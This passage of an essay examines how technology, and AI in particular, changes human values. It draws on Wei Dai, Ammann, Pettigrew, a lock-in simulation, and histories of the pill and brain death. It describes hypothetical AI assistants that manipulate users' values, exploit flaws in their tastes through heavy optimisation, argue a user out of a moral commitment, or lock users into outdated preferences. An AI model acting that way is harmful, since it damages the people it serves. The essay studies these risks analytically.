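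Danaher and Sætra reply that technology influences values without determining them. They follow Verbeek, who gives technologies "an active, though not a final, role in morality", and they count ideologies, institutions and material conditions among the other causes. Swierstra says that society and technology shape each other, and that there is nothing autonomous about technology. Even Winner, the most pessimistic of them, thinks that people direct technology, though he thinks their relationship with it is less simple than is usually assumed.

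This answers the strong version of the charge well. Phones that can receive email at midnight are sold both in countries that restrict such emails and in countries that don't, and the two imaginary offices developed different norms with the same phones. The softer version describes Danaher and Sætra's view better, but it isn't obviously a mistake. If phones made people nearly everywhere more likely to expect quick replies, and local customs only changed the size of the effect, that would be an interesting discovery.

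The modest reply is a weak claim, because hardly anyone would deny that technology plays some part in moral change. Van de Poel makes the view more informative by applying it to particular cases. He thinks value change has no general laws and no single cause, so researchers should explain one change in one place and check each time which mechanisms were at work. The timing of a change also matters. For example, Dutch people's personal values had already begun to shift when the contraceptive pill arrived, so some of what followed might have happened without it.

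## The view that such change is a danger even when the tool obeys

Van de Poel and the other philosophers of technology mostly set out to explain how values change. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks some changes would be harmful, and that an AI could cause them while doing exactly what people ask. He argued this in a 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. Few people have taken up the argument since. The AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists seven posts on the subject, four of them by Dai.

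Some alignment researchers call an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Like a devoted human assistant, such an AI can still misread an instruction or miss a side effect, such as a change in what the user wants.

The other problem Dai describes is deliberate manipulation, which the argument about obedient AI does not assume. He expects people to use their own AIs to change other people's values, and he thinks attackers will have the advantage because they can easily check whether someone has adopted the view they are promoting, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

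### Values outside the conditions that formed them

Dai starts from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may fail on a cow on a beach, because it learned to rely partly on the grass. Engineers call this distributional shift, which means that the system receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. A related weakness is the adversarial example, an input found by searching for the system's mistakes. Altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a good classifier confidently mistake one animal for another.

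Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of these weaknesses. He thinks people may judge sensibly only in a small range of situations, whose edges are hard to define. Outside that range, he thinks bad judgement may be common, rather than limited to a few rare cases like the bugs in most software.

He gives the example of Tom, who is playing a computer game on a very powerful machine and discovers that the game has evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May Tom switch it off? Does it help if he saves the game first, and does it still help if he never means to load it again? What if he can't save the creatures but could recreate them exactly from a single number, or if identical creatures are living on other machines? Leaving the game on isn't safe either, because if switching it off is fine, he could waste a lot of resources running it.

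Principles that sound right in ordinary life can also fail here. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that deleting the last copy of a digital person would be wrong because it would deprive everyone else of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. Dai imagines a universe of two isolated computers with one creature in each. One creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other's computer. It would lose no knowledge it ever had access to, so Aaronson's principle gives it no reason not to press the button.

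The game supports the modest claim better than the strong one. Tom will probably be puzzled, and puzzlement is a useful warning. The dangerous cases are those where people feel sure but are wrong. The Alignment Newsletter, in which the researcher Rohin Shah summarises work on AI alignment, mentions that people give many different answers to the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. But disagreement over a puzzle doesn't show that people would act badly if they faced such a choice.

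Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses a deeper doubt held by some philosophers, that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. A preference for one's own group, for example, may have spread because it helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it was right. If so, it could mislead people even in the conditions that produced it, so keeping them in familiar surroundings would not make their values reliable.

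### Four ways an obedient AI could do damage

An AI could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up. Suppose Ruth's landlord, Martin, owns a dozen flats. Until now he has known little about his tenants beyond whether they paid the rent. He asks an AI to reduce his losses, and it offers to predict which tenants are about to lose their jobs or leave their partners. Martin has never considered how much a landlord may know about a tenant's marriage, because he had no way of finding out. He has only days to work out how to handle other people's secrets, whereas doctors and priests have had centuries.

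AI could also offer options that some part of a person's motivation can't resist. Dai mentions more powerful versions of addiction to video games and social media. Ruth might ask for a serial story to help her unwind, plan to stop at eleven, and still be asking for the next chapter at two. She might regret some of those requests in the morning, even though the AI did what she asked each time.

Even an AI that honestly searches for what someone likes can go wrong, because it may find things she likes by mistake. Suppose the AI drafts stories for Ruth and correctly predicts the score out of ten she would give each one. For nearly every story, her score matches what she would think on reflection, and the best of those stories would get a 9. But one story in 100,000 sets off a quirk in her, so she would give it a 10 and later wish she had never read it.

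If the AI drafts ten stories and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks a bad one is about 1 in 10,000. If it drafts a million, about ten of them will be bad, and it will almost certainly pick one of those. Ruth's taste is equally reliable in both cases, and only the amount of searching differs. The example depends on the bad stories scoring higher than the best good ones. If no bad story could score above 8, a longer search would only help her. The AI makes no attempt to alter her scores, so the example doesn't require training that rewards it for influencing its users.

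The last route is argument. Ruth asks the AI whether she should keep visiting her father, who has dementia and no longer recognizes her. The AI sincerely tries to help and makes a moving argument that nobody owes visits to a person who can't remember them. Neither of them notices an error in the argument, and Ruth stops visiting.

Dai calls all of this the corruption of values, but only some of it is value change. The argument about Ruth's father may change what she thinks she owes people, which is a value. The search for stories exploits a flaw in her tastes without changing them. A developer who checked only for changes in her values would find nothing wrong with the stories.

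### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People's values guide them well only in situations fairly close to those that formed them.
2. Powerful AI will take people far outside those situations, often at their own request.
3. People's ability to notice and correct their moral mistakes will grow more slowly than AI changes their situation.
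4. An AI that only tries to do what its users want will not make up the difference.
5. So AI could badly damage its users' values even while it is aligned with them.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about speed. Careful reasoning has often served people well in new conditions, such as when they moved from villages to cities, but they usually had generations to adjust. Dai accepts that new technologies would bring new addictions even without AI, but he expects AI to make things worse by speeding up technology more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle it.

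To show how this could happen, he imagines a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an AI that is brilliant at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would rather that nobody had such weapons. But once several countries have the AI, they are likely to get the weapons much sooner, long before they get any wiser about using them. The world can become more dangerous even if each AI is perfectly aligned with its user.

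If AI were as good at ethics as at engineering, the claim about speed might be false. Martin could ask whether his new predictions were likely to make him a worse landlord and get a useful answer. The Alignment Newsletter concludes that researchers should work on AI that advances our philosophical abilities relative to our technological ones. It's hard to predict whether philosophy will keep up with technology, partly because nobody agrees on how to measure progress in ethics. Dai has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from corrupted values above 20% if superhuman AI arrives fairly soon, but that figure is a personal judgement.

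The fourth premise is plausible for careless users. A good assistant might warn Martin about the predictions without being asked. But if he doesn't mind how he changes, an AI that follows his wishes has little reason to repeat the warning. Landlords who do mind may also lose money to less concerned competitors.

Someone could also reject the first premise by asking how a person's values can be wrong if they are the standard by which she judges everything else. Dai replies that people's judgements may be close to random outside the familiar range, and that nobody should treat random answers as what a person really values. This reply works well for the computer game but less well for Ruth, whose new opinion about visiting her father may be firm and consistent with everything else she now believes. To call her opinion corrupt, Dai needs some standard besides consistency, such as what she would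 conclude with more time and better arguments.

### What power does to people

Psychologists have studied a small version of the first route. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis asked students to manage workers in a simulated business. Some managers could raise or cut pay and transfer or fire people, while others had to rely on persuasion. The students never saw the workers, and Kipnis had fixed the workers' output in advance, so both groups judged the same performance.

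The managers with power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work, and were less interested in meeting them. They were also more likely to attribute the workers' effort to their own control than to the workers' wish to do well. That belief is easy to form because a manager who can fire people seldom finds out whether they would have worked hard anyway. Martin could make the same mistake if his AI sent a stern letter to every tenant it thought might pay late.

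Kipnis's results are evidence of new beliefs and behaviour. They are weaker evidence of a change in basic preferences, because the study was small and lacked the follow-up of managers in unrelated situations that Bowles's test requires.

Later researchers argued that power brings out goals people already have. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh (2001) used a questionnaire to identify people who tend to respond to others' needs and people who tend to keep track of what they are owed. They seated some participants in a professor's chair and others in the guest's chair, then let them divide a set of tasks between themselves and another participant who had not yet arrived. In the professor's chair, people who tend to respond to others' needs took on more of the long tasks, while those who tend to keep track of what they are owed left more of them to the other participant.

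If that's right, power changed these people's options but not their values, which supports Stigler and Becker's view. The danger would remain, though, because a selfish person who did little harm while weak could do a lot once an AI gave them the means to pursue their goals. But the remedy would be different, because who got the power would matter more than how quickly they got it.

Research on power also has a mixed replication record. The best-known failure is power posing. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010, from a study of 42 people, that holding an expansive posture for a couple of minutes changed hormone levels and made people more willing to take risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015, participants felt more powerful, but their hormone levels and appetite for risk did not change. This is a reason to be cautious about studies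 that rely on slight cues, including a professor's chair. It tells us less about Kipnis's managers, who actually controlled pay and jobs within the simulation. None of these experiments followed people through months of real power, which is what Dai's argument is about.

### Who should check whom

Dai counts moral reflection among people's safety mechanisms, but some critics think it is more dangerous than gut feeling. A man with a grand theory of society may conclude that a whole class of people should be killed, and his gut feeling that this is monstrous may be all that stops him. Ruth might go back to her father because she feels uneasy on Sunday afternoon, even though she can't fault the argument.

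Dai first replied that gut feelings are shaped by a narrow set of cases, as the computer game shows. He then settled on a more moderate view, that feeling and reasoning should check each other. When the two conflict, people feel confused and can stop to think again. The check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when Ruth finds the visits painful and is glad of a reason to stop. It also fails if someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai thinks these defences often work against other people, though cults show that they sometimes don't. He doubts they would hold against a far more powerful search for weaknesses.

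Another response is that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and an AI that serves its users will serve those too. Ruth's first-week rule about sending her back to Tom is one example. Such rules are a sensible precaution, but many people don't think ahead enough to make them, and an AI can't act on wishes its user has never formed. It could ask, but if people are as impressionable as Dai fears, even the question might shape the answer.

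Dai also objects in principle. Mathematicians have preferences about how their beliefs will change, but only because they want to believe what is true. In the same way, if there are truths about what is valuable, Ruth's wishes about her future values are her best guess at how to find them, and she could be wrong. Someone who thinks there are no such truths can ignore this objection, but still has to deal with users who have no wishes about how their values change.

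Dai's own proposal is for the AI to aim at what people would conclude if they lived somewhere safe and familiar, with their needs met and nobody trying to manipulate them. In practice it would learn mostly from real people, but disregard them if their values seemed to have become corrupt. The obvious risk is that the AI might mistake a real improvement for corruption and lock in the old values.

Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that he would often trust real people with something at stake over idealised people reasoning from a distance. In discussion he gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Dai answered that idealised people could also choose to have the experience, once they were ready and had worked out how to do so safely. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection.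 In practice, though, nobody can consult idealised people, and an AI that predicts their opinions may predict them badly.

Shah would rather train the people who supervise AI systems so that they don't have these weaknesses. An AI could then learn from its supervisors to consider whether people are ready for a new technology before handing it over. Dai replied that this would give the supervisors great power, with a high risk of corrupting them. Shah agreed that this could be a problem, though perhaps not a fatal one. If Kipnis was right, one early sign of corruption would be supervisors crediting their own control whenever users behaved well.

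## The view that changing preferences are part of a good life

An AI that protected people's values by keeping to their old ones could harm them in a different way. Suppose that at 25 Ruth tells her AI that she loves big parties, hates cooking and finds opera dull. At 40 she still gets party invitations, takeaway menus and pop music, because the AI relies on what she told it at 25. This is called lock-in, where a system keeps acting on a person's earlier preferences and so prevents her from revising them.

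In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts from 2023, the alignment researcher Nora Ammann argues that AI developers have to keep their systems from changing people's values illegitimately and from blocking legitimate changes. The second requirement rests on the common thought that growing up involves coming to care about new things. Many parents and late-starting musicians would say that they care most about things that once didn't interest them. If they are right, a tool that had satisfied all their early preferences and stopped them from forming new ones would have harmed them.

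### Drift, choice and transformation

An AI that serves informed preferences can handle changes that come from learning new facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but they point out that people also change through drift, choice and transformation.

Ruth's love of parties might fade over ten years without her deciding or discovering anything. She might choose to change, for example by practising the piano so that she can appreciate it better. Or she might have a child and find that her priorities have been transformed. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has seen this happen to friends who became parents. They still liked their friends as much as ever, but they now cared more about time with their child. According to L. A. Paul, who wrote *Transformative Experience*, nobody can fully know in advance what such an experience will be like, which also makes the change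 hard to predict.

In all three cases, Ruth may know the same relevant facts before and after her preferences change, so the AI can't find the right answer by imagining a better-informed Ruth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant would let her values change through exploration, reflection, choice or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Drift is the most doubtful of these, because Ruth's month of confiding in the AI could count as drift, and an assistant that accepted all drift would have no reason to question changes it had caused itself.

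### Working towards a value

At 40, Ruth signs up for a class on opera. The first recordings bore her, but she suspects she is missing something. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for this work of acquiring a value that one doesn't yet fully have.

Callard says Ruth has a proleptic reason for listening to opera, one based on a partial grasp of something good that she expects to understand better later. When she does understand it, her present reason will seem inadequate to her. Love of opera can't be her reason, because she doesn't love it. If she only wanted to impress a colleague, she could stop once the colleague was impressed.

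Stigler and Becker would call the class an investment in consumption capital. But an investor usually knows what return she wants and gives up if it looks poor, whereas Ruth is still acquiring the standard by which she will judge the return. If she is bored in the sixth week, she may conclude that she hasn't yet learned how to listen, rather than that opera is bad.

An AI that learned from her ratings would treat her boredom as a reason to play something lighter. To help her, it would have to keep playing music that she rates badly. This would sometimes be a mistake, because people also persist out of snobbery or stubbornness, and their ratings look the same.

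The AI could instead go by Ruth's wish to become someone who loves opera. That wouldn't help with drift or transformation, because people often go through those without having wanted to change.

### Weighing the values of different selves

Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade with the question of whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that being a parent would change what he valued. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that someone in this position should decide as if on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves. On questions of fact she should rely on her present beliefs, because all her selves want to believe what is true. On questions of value, she should take a weighted average:

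V(a) = w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + w₃U₃(a)

Here U₁, U₂ and U₃ measure how good option a is by her past, present and future values. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. She should pick the option with the highest V. When she is unsure how things will turn out, she also averages over the possible outcomes.

One of his examples is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and she expects that after police training she would value conformity more. Pettigrew gives the two careers these scores:

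| Career | By her past values | By her present values | By the values she would have later in that job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |

Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights. If w is the weight on her future self, the police score 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w, which is more than 6 when w is above 1/4. With equal weights of 1/3, the police score about 7.3 and she should choose the police. If she gives her future self a weight of only 1/5, the police score 5.2 and she should choose conservation.

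The result also depends on how well the job would come to suit her. When Pettigrew first describes Aneri, he supposes that police work would fit her later values only very slightly better than conservation fits her present ones. If the 18 were a 7, her future self would need a weight above 4/5 to change the decision.

Pettigrew offers reasons for giving some selves more weight than others, though he doesn't give one set of weights for everyone. A past self may deserve some weight if she made sacrifices that benefit the present self. A self in the distant future may deserve less, because she will share fewer of the present self's memories and beliefs. He also gives less weight to selves whose values are very different from the present self's.

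He supports this last reason with a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Pyotr, a young Russian socialist, signs a document that will give his future estates to the peasants. Only his wife Anna can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. If Parfit is right, holding someone to his earlier preferences isn't always a failure.

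Critics of the rule can object that averaging Aneri's 18 and her 6 makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. Otherwise, it is like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one. Pettigrew admits that the answer can also depend on how finely she describes her options. In an example about adopting a girl called Sophie, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. Once he divides the outcomes by whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and tracks how his feelings about each would develop, adopting scores 0. He recommends describing the options in enough detail to cover everything that any of his selves cares about, which would be hard to do when making a real decision.

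Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the rule treats a person as a series of separate selves and ignores the unity of a life. For an AI, another problem is who sets the weights. Aneri would be sent to the police academy if the developer chose 1/3 but not if the developer chose 1/5.

### A simulation of lock-in

An assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, July 2026) makes this point and uses a simulation to explore what could happen if everyone had such an assistant.

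They represent values as points in a space. V is what a person values, M is her AI's picture of what she values, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in current conditions. At each step, V and M change as follows:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w measures how fast people learn from the world, and λ measures how fast the AI updates its picture of them. The researchers call α "alignment strength", but they explain it as how strongly the AI pulls its user towards that picture. In the full simulation, people also experiment at random and move towards their neighbours' values.

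Utility, the researchers' measure of how well people do, falls as V moves away from E. People also leave some tasks to their AI, which acts on M, so utility also falls when M is out of date. In the standard set-up, they followed 1,000 people and their assistants for 10,000 steps while E slowly drifted. The stronger the AI's pull, the lower the population's utility at the end.

To see why, take one person and a steady drift. The equations then put her (1/w)(1 + α/λ) steps behind the world. The standard value of w is 0.05, which gives these delays:

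| AI's pull (α) | AI's updating speed (λ) | Steps behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 |

The second row uses the standard settings, under which the assistant doubles her delay. Faster updating removes most of the extra delay caused by a strong pull, but even an assistant that adopts her latest values at every step leaves her ten steps further behind than she would be without one.

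Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in E and measured how long people took to regain 90% of their earlier utility. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, and faster updating again shortened them considerably. After one very large change, people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) remained badly adapted but kept using their assistants. The simulated people use an AI less when its picture of them looks wrong, and here that picture was still accurate because neither the person nor the AI had changed.

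If institutions follow public opinion, lock-in can slow change across a whole society. When institutions adjust to people's values as fast as people learn from the world, the researchers' formula gives the speed of social change as a fraction of what outside forces alone would produce: one half without AI, and one third with the standard assistant.

The harm in the model follows almost directly from its assumptions. Tomašev and colleagues assume that the AI pulls people towards their past, but the experiments they cite on AI influence mostly show people moving towards new opinions. They also leave out how useful an assistant might be, which could offset the delay it causes. Everyone in the model has an AI with the same settings. Nobody is born or dies, so the model excludes the generational change that Inglehart emphasised.

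The most questionable assumption is that preferences should always move towards E. If a society were drifting towards accepting the loss of human rights, people who lagged behind would be protecting something valuable. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which also limits their proposed remedy, that the AI weaken its pull and update faster whenever its user falls behind. To do this well, the AI would have to know which values suit the world and which new ones are worth adopting.

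The ratio α/λ is still informative. An assistant can safely rely on an outdated picture of its user's preferences if it has little influence on her, but not if it is very persuasive. A developer who made an AI more persuasive without making it update that picture faster would increase the risk of lock-in.

### Coming to like what is left

The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is about adaptive preferences, which people adjust to what they can get, usually without noticing. The title comes from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If people often adjust their preferences this way, their later approval of a change is weak evidence that it was good.

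Suppose Tom stops ringing, and a year later Ruth says that she never much enjoyed his company and that the AI suits her better. She may have discovered what she really likes, or she may have made the best of losing a friend, and she would say the same thing in either case.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, argue that people's preferences adapt to the conditions they live in, including oppressive ones. Kanwal and Tran (2026) add in *Constructive Alignment* that feminist and critical race scholars refuse to take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value when unequal power has shaped them. If a woman who has never been allowed to work says she doesn't want to, an AI that simply went by her answer would help to keep her at home.

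Later approval can mislead even when nobody is oppressed. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel, knowing that he will get so absorbed in either that he will be glad he picked it. He therefore can't use the fact that he would be glad to have read the thriller as a reason to prefer it. In a paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything, Pettigrew discusses a related worry from Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

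Pettigrew's weights offer some protection. Someone who comes to accept oppression will end up with values far from her present ones, so her contented future self counts for less. But Ruth's values may change just as much if she comes to love opera as if she learns to do without friends, and the weights would then discount both future selves equally.

Elster suggested looking at what happens when the lost option comes back. People seldom unlearn what experience has taught them, so if Tom returns and Ruth immediately prefers him again, she had probably only adapted to his absence. If she spends time with both and still prefers the AI, she has more likely learned something about what she likes. But lost friends don't always come back, and after enough years Ruth might not want Tom even if she had only adapted.

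### Judging how the change came about

Defenders of change can reply that the process matters more than the person's later verdict. Ruth's new preferences may seem bad by her old standards and good by her new ones, and neither set of standards is neutral. But other people can still ask how she got from one to the other. Ammann borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes how institutions work and come to power rather than whether their decisions are good. A change of preferences is legitimate if it comes from a process the person has good reason to accept.

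Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley keeps getting jazz videos from a recommendation system and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, but most people would object to how Elsa acquired it and not to how Daniel did.

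Ammann attributes the difference to how much each person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult set out to weaken Elsa's ability to leave. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley hadn't gone looking for jazz, and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

Ruth's month with the AI most resembles Finley's case. Ruth chose to type every evening and could have stopped, but she was looking for a listener and never set out to change what she wanted from her friends. Ammann's account therefore leaves unclear how to judge the unintended changes that ordinary use of a tool can cause.

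Ammann presents the account as a starting point, and its two conditions are hard to make exact. Parents can't stop halfway through having a child, yet few people think the resulting change in their values is illegitimate. Children don't direct their own moral education, so Ammann plans to test the account on parenting and schooling. Being able to stop is also a weak safeguard if the change removes the wish to stop. Ruth, for example, might agree each week to see one fewer friend, and be quite happy with the result by the tenth week.

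Kanwal and Tran propose a longer list of conditions. They want people's values to develop coherently, from good information and without manipulation. They also want the changes to leave people more capable and to be ones people endorse on reflection. The list makes it easier to say what went wrong with Elsa, but its conditions can conflict. Someone who leaves a strict religion may go through years of incoherence before she reaches values she endorses, so an AI that tried to keep her values coherent might hold her back.

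Endorsement on reflection also runs into Elster's problem, because a person reflects with the values she has at the time. Elsa might think carefully about the cult and conclude that its methods were fine. An AI would need a view about which kinds of reflection to trust in order to overrule her. Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal objectives for an AI whose users can change, and they also find it hard to say which influences are legitimate.

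## What the historical cases show

We can't judge whether a change in values was legitimate until we know that values changed. Imagined users like Ruth and Tom can't show how often tools change people's values, but there are some real cases in history. In each one, people's values may have changed or only their behavior, and the technology may or may not have been the cause.

### The contraceptive pill

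The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill in 1960. Married women took it up quickly, but until the late 1960s no state let doctors prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent. Some women got it by pretending to be engaged. Around 1970 most states lowered the age of majority or gave minors more rights, and single women began to use the pill in large numbers.

Women's careers and marriages changed abruptly at about the same time. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Almost half of female college graduates born in 1950 married before age 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957.

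These women may have wanted the same things as their mothers. The economists Goldin and Katz explain the change by what a career required of women. Before the pill, a woman who started a long professional training had to give up sex for years or risk a pregnancy that could end her career. The pill removed most of that risk. It also made it easier for couples to put off marriage, so a woman who finished law school found more men still single. This second effect helped even women who never took the pill. Stigler and Becker could accept this explanation because it doesn't require anyone's tastes to change.

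The same explanation can account for survey answers that seem to show new wants. In 1963, 80% of non-Catholic female college students wanted at least three children. Ten years later, 29% of college women did. Goldin and Katz treat these answers as trade-offs between family and career, since a woman gives up more for a third child if she has to leave a job as a lawyer. To learn whether women had come to like large families less, researchers would have had to ask how many children they would want if having children didn't hurt their careers.

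Goldin and Katz compared states to find out whether the pill caused later marriages. Suppose the share of graduates marrying before 23 falls from 50% to 44% in a state that gives minors access to the pill, and from 50% to 46% in a state that doesn't. The second state's drop serves as a no-tool baseline for the whole first state. It suggests what would have happened there without access, so economists attribute only the extra two points to access. They call this a difference-in-differences estimate.

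Goldin and Katz found that access to the pill reduced the share of graduates who married early by about two percentage points, or about three when they looked at access by age 17. Depending on the measure, access explained between 24% and 37% of the fall in early marriage between graduates born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s.

Goldin and Katz have weaker evidence on careers. They estimate that the pill accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points of a 1.7-point rise in the share of college-educated women working as lawyers and doctors. But they compare women born in different years, so other changes that affected the same generations could explain the rise. They say feminism is the hardest rival explanation to assess.

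### Abortion and the pill

Comparing states works only if researchers know when each state changed its laws. The economist Caitlin Myers checked statutes, court rulings and newspapers, and dated the change differently from Goldin and Katz in 27 states. When she used her dates with their data in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?* (2012), the two-point effect fell to almost exactly zero.

She also took more account of abortion. A few states legalised it around 1970, and the Supreme Court did so nationwide in 1973. Minors often gained access to the pill and to abortion at about the same time, so a researcher could easily credit one with the effects of the other. Myers's 2012 draft, an early version of an article she published in 2017, estimates how much access to abortion reduced the share of women who had done each of these things before they were 19:

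| Before age 19 | Abortion legal, minors needed a parent's consent | Abortion legal, minors could consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave birth | 2.8 points | 5.0 points |
| Married | 4.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Married and gave birth within eight months | 3.2 points | 5.6 points |

Access to the pill had small and statistically insignificant effects on all three. Myers suggests that the pill made pregnancy less likely for each teenager who had sex, but many more teenagers were having sex, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. Legal abortion then prevented many of the births and hurried weddings that would have followed.

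The effect also depended on the options women already had. Where minors could consent to an abortion, early births fell by 14.4 points among black women and 3.6 points among white women. Myers thinks black women may have been less able to get an illegal abortion through a regular doctor, so the new law expanded their options more.

Myers (2017) concludes in *The Power of Abortion Policy* that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution, while abortion allowed large numbers of women to delay marriage and motherhood. Her findings are strong evidence against the claim that the pill caused later marriages, but weaker evidence against an effect on careers, which she didn't test. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review by the Institute for Women's Policy Research, suggests that a girl who knows she will be able to decide when to have children may plan a different life before she uses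 contraception.

The pill may also have mattered more for women who couldn't easily get an abortion. When Myers left out states where women could easily travel elsewhere for an abortion, access to the pill reduced births before 19 by 2.4 points, while access to abortion reduced them by 6.4. But all of these estimates measure what women did, and a woman can marry later without changing her mind about marriage.

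### What happened to sexual morality

Opinions about sex are closer to values. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), a study of large moral changes in which technology played a part, cites surveys of Americans' views on premarital sex. The share who thought it was "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% by the 2010s.

Contraception could have produced this change indirectly. Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2010), in *From Shame To Game In One Hundred Years*, argue that parents, churches and states taught strict sexual rules partly because births outside marriage were costly. As contraception improved, they had less reason to do so.

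Under this explanation, parents can keep the same aims, as Stigler and Becker would expect, and respond only to changed circumstances, yet still raise a daughter with different basic preferences. Her mother felt ashamed of sex outside marriage even when there was no chance of pregnancy, but the daughter was never taught to feel that shame and doesn't.

If the standard itself changed, people should also judge differently in cases where the pill makes no difference. The pill does nothing for a gay couple, yet Hopster and colleagues mention an argument that it helped make homosexuality more acceptable. The argument is that once people approved of sex that couldn't lead to children, it was harder to object to gay relationships on the ground that they couldn't produce children. This would be a real change in values, but gay activists were campaigning during the same decades, and it's very hard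 to separate their influence from the pill's.

New values also helped to produce the pill. Reformers like Margaret Sanger wanted women to be free to enjoy sex without risking pregnancy. Sanger founded the American Birth Control League in 1921, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for research on an oral contraceptive. Scholars also describe an earlier sexual revolution in the 1920s. Hopster and colleagues therefore call contraceptives an enabling technology, meaning that they made the change in sexual values much easier but did not start it alone.

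### The ventilator and the definition of death

In the 1950s, hospitals began using mechanical ventilators for patients who couldn't breathe. Until then, a person's brain, breathing and heart had usually failed within minutes of one another, so doctors seldom had to decide which failure counted as death. With a ventilator, the heart could keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1959, two French doctors, Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon, described patients in this condition.

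In December 1967 Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town. The next month, Harvard Medical School set up a committee on the definition of death, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher. In August 1968 the committee proposed that doctors should declare a patient dead if the brain had permanently stopped working, even if the heart was still beating. Doctors were to check that the patient showed no response, movement, breathing or reflexes, confirm this with a flat brain-wave recording, and repeat the tests a day later. American states later wrote brain death into law.

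Doctors may have kept the same values. Suppose a surgeon believes that nobody may kill one patient to save another. In 1960 she refuses to take the heart of a patient on a ventilator because she thinks he is alive. By 1970 she thinks a patient in the same condition is dead, so she takes his heart. She follows the same rule both times, but in 1970 she does something she would have called killing in 1960.

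Historians disagree about why the definition of death changed. The committee cited the burden of treating patients who would never recover and the controversy that the old definition could cause over obtaining organs. Mita Giacomini, who studied the committee's papers for *A Change of Heart and a Change of Mind?* (1997), emphasises the influence of transplantation. Beecher had written to the dean in October 1967 that hospitals had patients waiting for donors. The dean later objected to a sentence in a draft because it suggested that the committee wanted to redefine death to get organs.

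Calixto Machado and colleagues argue the opposite in *The Concept of Brain Death Did Not Evolve to Benefit Organ Transplants* (2007). Mollaret and Goulon described the condition years before the first heart transplant, which supports this view. The historian Gary Belkin also gives more weight to Beecher's worries about when doctors should stop treating hopeless cases.

Both sides could be partly right. The French work explains where the concept came from, and Beecher's letter helps explain why a committee took it up when it did. If the demand for organs was decisive, doctors adjusted a moral concept to suit a new technique, much as Winner's theory of reverse adaptation predicts. If the hopeless cases were decisive, doctors had met a new condition and worked out what to call it. Under either explanation, doctors need not have changed what they valued for its own sake.

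The ventilator made it necessary to decide whether a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead, since without a ventilator the heart soon stops too. But it didn't determine the answer. Japanese hospitals had the same machines, and a disputed heart transplant in 1968 made many people in Japan suspicious of brain death. Japan didn't pass a law allowing transplants from brain-dead donors until 1997, and at first it applied only to people who had agreed in writing to donate.

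### The plough

The pill and the ventilator are still in use, so nobody can see which values would survive without them. Ploughs have disappeared from most people's lives, but their effects seem to have lasted.

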